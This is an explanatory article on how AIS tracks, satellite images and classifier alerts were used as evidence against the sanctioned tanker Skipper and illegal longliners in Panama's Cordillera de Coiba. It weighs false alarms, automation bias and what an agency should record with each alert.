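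A magistrate judge in Washington signed a seizure warrant on 26 November 2025, and the US Coast Guard boarded the ship on 10 December, according to *U.S. Unseals Warrant for Tanker Seized by Coast Guard*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. The seizure was based on a law on assets linked to terrorism, because OFAC had tied the ship to a network supporting Hezbollah and Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The ship was also falsely claiming Guyana's flag, which Barr and Colarossi say arguably allowed the boarding, but not necessarily a forfeiture.

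It isn't public whether a classifier first drew attention to the Skipper. In its order *In the Matter of the Seizure of the M/T Skipper*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let the government black out details of its investigation before releasing the warrant papers. The Washington Times (2025) describes the resulting 27 pages as heavily redacted.

More evidence emerged in February 2026, when the government filed a complaint asking for permanent ownership of the ship and its oil. Published accounts of the complaint mention no classifier, but they do describe several kinds of evidence:

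- Tracking data and satellite images supported claims that the ship had broadcast false positions in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Guinea in 2024 and 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Seeks Forfeiture for Tanker and Oil Cargo Seized off Venezuela* (2026).
- Bills of lading, the documents that describe a cargo and its destination, assigned 1.1 million barrels to Cuba's state oil importer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Forfeiture of Oil Tanker and 1.8M Barrels of Crude* gives this figure.
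- A confidential informant said the ship had loaded seven million barrels of Iranian crude in two years (Baird Maritime's *US seeks ownership of oil tanker and 1.8 million barrels*).
- People on board said the ship had first headed for Cuba and then received orders to sail to Asia (NTD's *DOJ Sues for Ownership of Oil Tanker That Allegedly Violated Venezuela Sanctions*).

Software may well have helped compare the tracks with the images. But tracks and images don't show who was buying the oil, so the government needed documents and witnesses for that. The people on board spoke only after the boarding, so their statements can't have supported the warrant.

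Inside GNSS's *Dark Fleet Tanker Spoofing Exposed Off Venezuela* summarises a BBC Verify investigation, which found that the Skipper repeatedly broadcast a false position at Iraq's Basrah terminal. The terminal's logs had no record of the ship, and satellite images showed it at Kharg Island, an Iranian oil terminal. The logs are a particularly good check because a crew can't change them by broadcasting a false position.

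Investigators also combined tracks and images in the case of the tanker Courageous, which stopped broadcasting for four months in 2019. Satellite images from that period show it transferring oil to a North Korean ship, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Oil Tanker Used to Violate Sanctions Against North Korea*. CSIS's *What the Bella-1 Teaches Us About Targeting Shadow Fleets* counts 379 AIS signals indicating rendezvous in Iranian waters by the Bella 1, a tanker later renamed Marinera. It calls the pattern a compelling circumstantial case, but says only satellite imagery could definitively confirm a transfer.

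An image of two ships side by side does not prove that they transferred cargo. gCaptain's article describes the gas tanker CCH GAS, which images showed beside a sanctioned ship off Malaysia in October 2025 while the tanker's AIS position was elsewhere. The article concludes that the evidence is "consistent with" a transfer of Russian gas. That description is fair, but the evidence would also be consistent with the two ships meeting and then abandoning the transfer.

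On 4 December 2026, Judge Carl Nichols dismissed the Skipper case because the government hadn't established that the court had legal authority to hear it (Bloomberg's *Trump Loses Bid to Sell Seized Oil Tanker in Sanctions Blow*), so the court never decided whether the evidence against the ship was good enough. The law in question covers property in a foreign country, but the ship was on the high seas. The government may file again, according to The Rio Times' *US Judge Drops Seized Venezuela Tanker Case* (2026), which an automated newsroom produced.

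By March 2026 the government had spent $47 million holding the ship and its oil. It valued the ship at $10 million, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Seeks Immediate Sale of Shadow Tanker After Landing Crude Oil Cargo* (2026). The owner, Windward Shipmanagement (not the analytics company Windward), may get the tanker back, but the oil has already been sold.

### Longliners in the Cordillera de Coiba

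The software's contribution is easier to see in Panama's case against longliners, boats that fish with long lines of baited hooks. Panama bans longlining throughout the Cordillera de Coiba, a protected area of about 67,900 square kilometres in the Pacific. In January 2025 the authorities announced that they had caught 16 boats fishing there.

Accounts differ on who found the boats and how many there were. Global Fishing Watch's *From Detection to Deterrence* says that Panama's fisheries authority, ARAP, spotted 14 from its own monitoring centre. Grist's sponsored article credits Global Fishing Watch and Ai2 with detecting the same number. Skylight's *Tip and Cue Case Study* counts 16 in a satellite image and says the authorities seized six. Mongabay's *What happened to the vessels Panama busted in 2025 for fishing* (2026) cites government files, obtained by a Panamanian nonprofit, that list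 21 boats, seven of them seized. The 14 in the first two accounts are probably the boats the authorities tracked but did not seize.

Skylight automatically ordered a high-resolution satellite image whenever a vessel entered the area without broadcasting AIS. An image from 17 January showed the longliners, some with signs of active fishing. The authorities had already been following boats in the area for a week. They seized the seven boats on 20 January after captains ignored warnings to leave.

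People then had to work out what the boats had been doing, mainly from the vessel monitoring system (VMS), which reports a boat's position privately to regulators. Analysts at Global Fishing Watch examined the 14 boats' VMS tracks over whole trips, because slow movement can look like fishing to a non-expert. They also helped ARAP compare the tracks with logbooks and landing declarations where these existed.

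Some tracks showed boats moving at under six knots on irregular courses. Panamanian law also prohibits such movement inside the protected area. This made the cases easier to prove, because a position record can establish slow movement without anyone having to infer that hooks were in the water.

ARAP dropped its cases against all seven boats that the authorities had caught in person, but fined all 14 that it had only tracked. It said that several of the seven had no VMS and that none had fishing gear in the water when the patrol arrived. The nonprofit's legal manager, Joana Abrego, objects that two of the seven did have VMS and that the law required the others to carry it. ARAP says a different law takes precedence.

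The owners of the other 14 appealed, and ARAP reduced eight of the fines, one of them to zero. It had based some fines on the value of the tuna the boats landed, but couldn't show that all the tuna came from the protected area. The largest remaining fine was $12,000. Panama's environment ministry imposed separate sanctions on 13 of the 21 boats, and appeals against those are still open. The status of the criminal cases isn't public.

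At least six boats stayed in the area for more than five days, which makes it hard to believe fishers' explanation that those boats were only passing through. A square of the same size would be about 260 km across, and a boat at six knots covers that distance in a day. But a long stay doesn't show how much a boat caught there, and the VMS record is incomplete. One boat had 39 gaps in its transmissions inside the area and another had a gap of more than nine hours.

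Global Fishing Watch says vessel tracking has since shown a drop in illegal activity. The fines may well have caused the drop, but tracking data leaves out boats without trackers, and several of the seized boats had none.

### Honest ships under suspicion

Documented cases of wrongful suspicion are much rarer than the example with 495 false alarms would suggest. There appears to be no public record of an authority boarding, listing or fining a named merchant ship because of false AIS data that its crew wasn't responsible for. This is weak evidence that it never happens, since an analyst who drops a mistaken alert has no reason to announce it. The best-documented false accusation involves a warship, HMS Defender, which false AIS data showed approaching Sevastopol.

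GNSS interference is the most likely cause of mistakes about merchant ships. *Kpler Expands 'Dark Fleet' Tracking With Airbus Satellite Deal* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the tracking company Kpler is adding daily satellite images, partly to distinguish interference from deliberate manipulation. The images alone can't do this, because an honest ship under interference also broadcasts a position that doesn't match them.

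Suppose the agency in the invented example orders an image for each of the 585 alerts. The images show that 72 of the 90 deceivers aren't where they claim to be, and neither are about 10 of the 495 honest ships (2%). If the agency keeps only those alerts, 88% are correct. But if interference had shifted the reported positions of 200 honest ships, those ships would fail the image check too, and only 26% of the alerts the agency kept would be correct.

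On 5 July 2025, the tanker Skipper's broadcast position jumped into a circling pattern at an Iranian oil terminal for 33 minutes, which SkyTruth attributes to outside interference. A few hours later its track became unrealistic in a different way, and over the next four days it seemed to lead towards Iraqi waters. A radar image from 6 July showed no ship at the broadcast position, and the tanker appeared at Kharg Island on 8 July.

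SkyTruth concludes that the second episode was very likely deliberate. This is convincing because the false track lasted for days and hid a visit to an Iranian oil terminal. SkyTruth doesn't mention nearby ships. If they reported normal positions during those days, the case against the crew would be even stronger.

### Finding ships and judging them

Those who favour classifiers mostly want to use them to direct patrols. Grist's article describes fisheries agencies with too few analysts and patrol vessels for the enormous areas they watch, and says that more than 300 organisations in about 70 countries use Skylight. In the invented example, a patrol that followed the alerts would find a deceiver in about 15 of every 100 inspections, compared with one if it chose ships at random. It would still find about six after the deceivers adapted. A low positive predictive value is therefore no reason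 to avoid using alerts this way, as long as inspections do little harm to honest crews.

Critics worry that reviewers will accept alerts without examining the evidence properly, a tendency called automation bias. Global Fishing Watch and Ai2 say that people remain responsible for assessing the evidence, and the article acknowledges that a flagged vessel may be operating legally. But human review helps only if reviewers reject false alerts. If they keep all the correct alerts and reject 90% of the 495 false ones, 65% of the remaining alerts are correct, compared with 27% if they reject only half of the false ones.

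Nobody seems to have published how often maritime analysts overrule mistaken alerts. An agency could measure this by mixing known false alerts into the normal queue and counting how many its analysts reject. This wouldn't help with ships the classifier clears, since nobody normally reviews those.

A second objection is that the accused may be unable to contest the evidence. The Panamanian owners could challenge ARAP's reading of the VMS records and its use of their catch figures, and more than half of them got their fines reduced. The Skipper's owner, however, faced a redacted warrant and an anonymous informant. An owner can ask a US court to return seized property, but only in the district where the seizure took place (HSF Kramer's *US vessel seizures and pursuit of dark fleet oil tankers*). That rule is hard to apply to a ship seized on the high seas.

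A secret classifier would add to the problem. An owner can dispute a claimed position with a logbook or a port receipt, but can hardly dispute a score of 0.97 without knowing which data and model produced it. Governments have reasons for secrecy, since publishing a detection method helps crews evade it. But those reasons justify withholding details during an investigation better than they justify permanently taking property on evidence the owner never saw.

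### What to keep with an alert

A usable record lets somebody who distrusts the alert repeat the analysis. It should include the following:

- **Raw data.** The agency needs the messages as they arrived, with reception times and the receiving stations, and the original images. A cleaned-up track may lack the jumps that distinguish interference from a false declaration. Gaps belong in the record too, like the 39 in one Panamanian boat's transmissions.
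- **Model version.** This covers the classifier, its settings and the threshold in force that day. Without them, nobody can tell whether a later, different answer comes from new evidence or from a new model.
- **Uncertainty.** Alongside the score, the record needs the classifier's error rates on similar ships in similar waters, and should say whether the labels behind those rates came from AIS. For an image with no ship in it, the record should say how often the detector misses a ship of that size.
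- **Independent confirmation.** The analyst should name the source and say why the same deception couldn't have affected it. Basrah's terminal logs would qualify, but a second tracking website that uses the same AIS messages would not.
- **Rejected explanations.** For a false position, these include interference, faulty equipment and another transmitter using the ship's identity. The analyst should write down what ruled each one out, or that nothing did.

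The agency should keep a shorter version for ships it clears. If inspectors later catch one of the 70 missed deceivers, analysts can look for other ships that passed the same way.

Agencies may need to keep these records for years. The Skipper's false track of July 2025 was part of a case that a judge dismissed 17 months later without ruling on the evidence, and the government can still refile it. A developer could easily retrain a classifier several times in that period, so an agency that relies on a classifier should store a working copy of the version that raised the alert.
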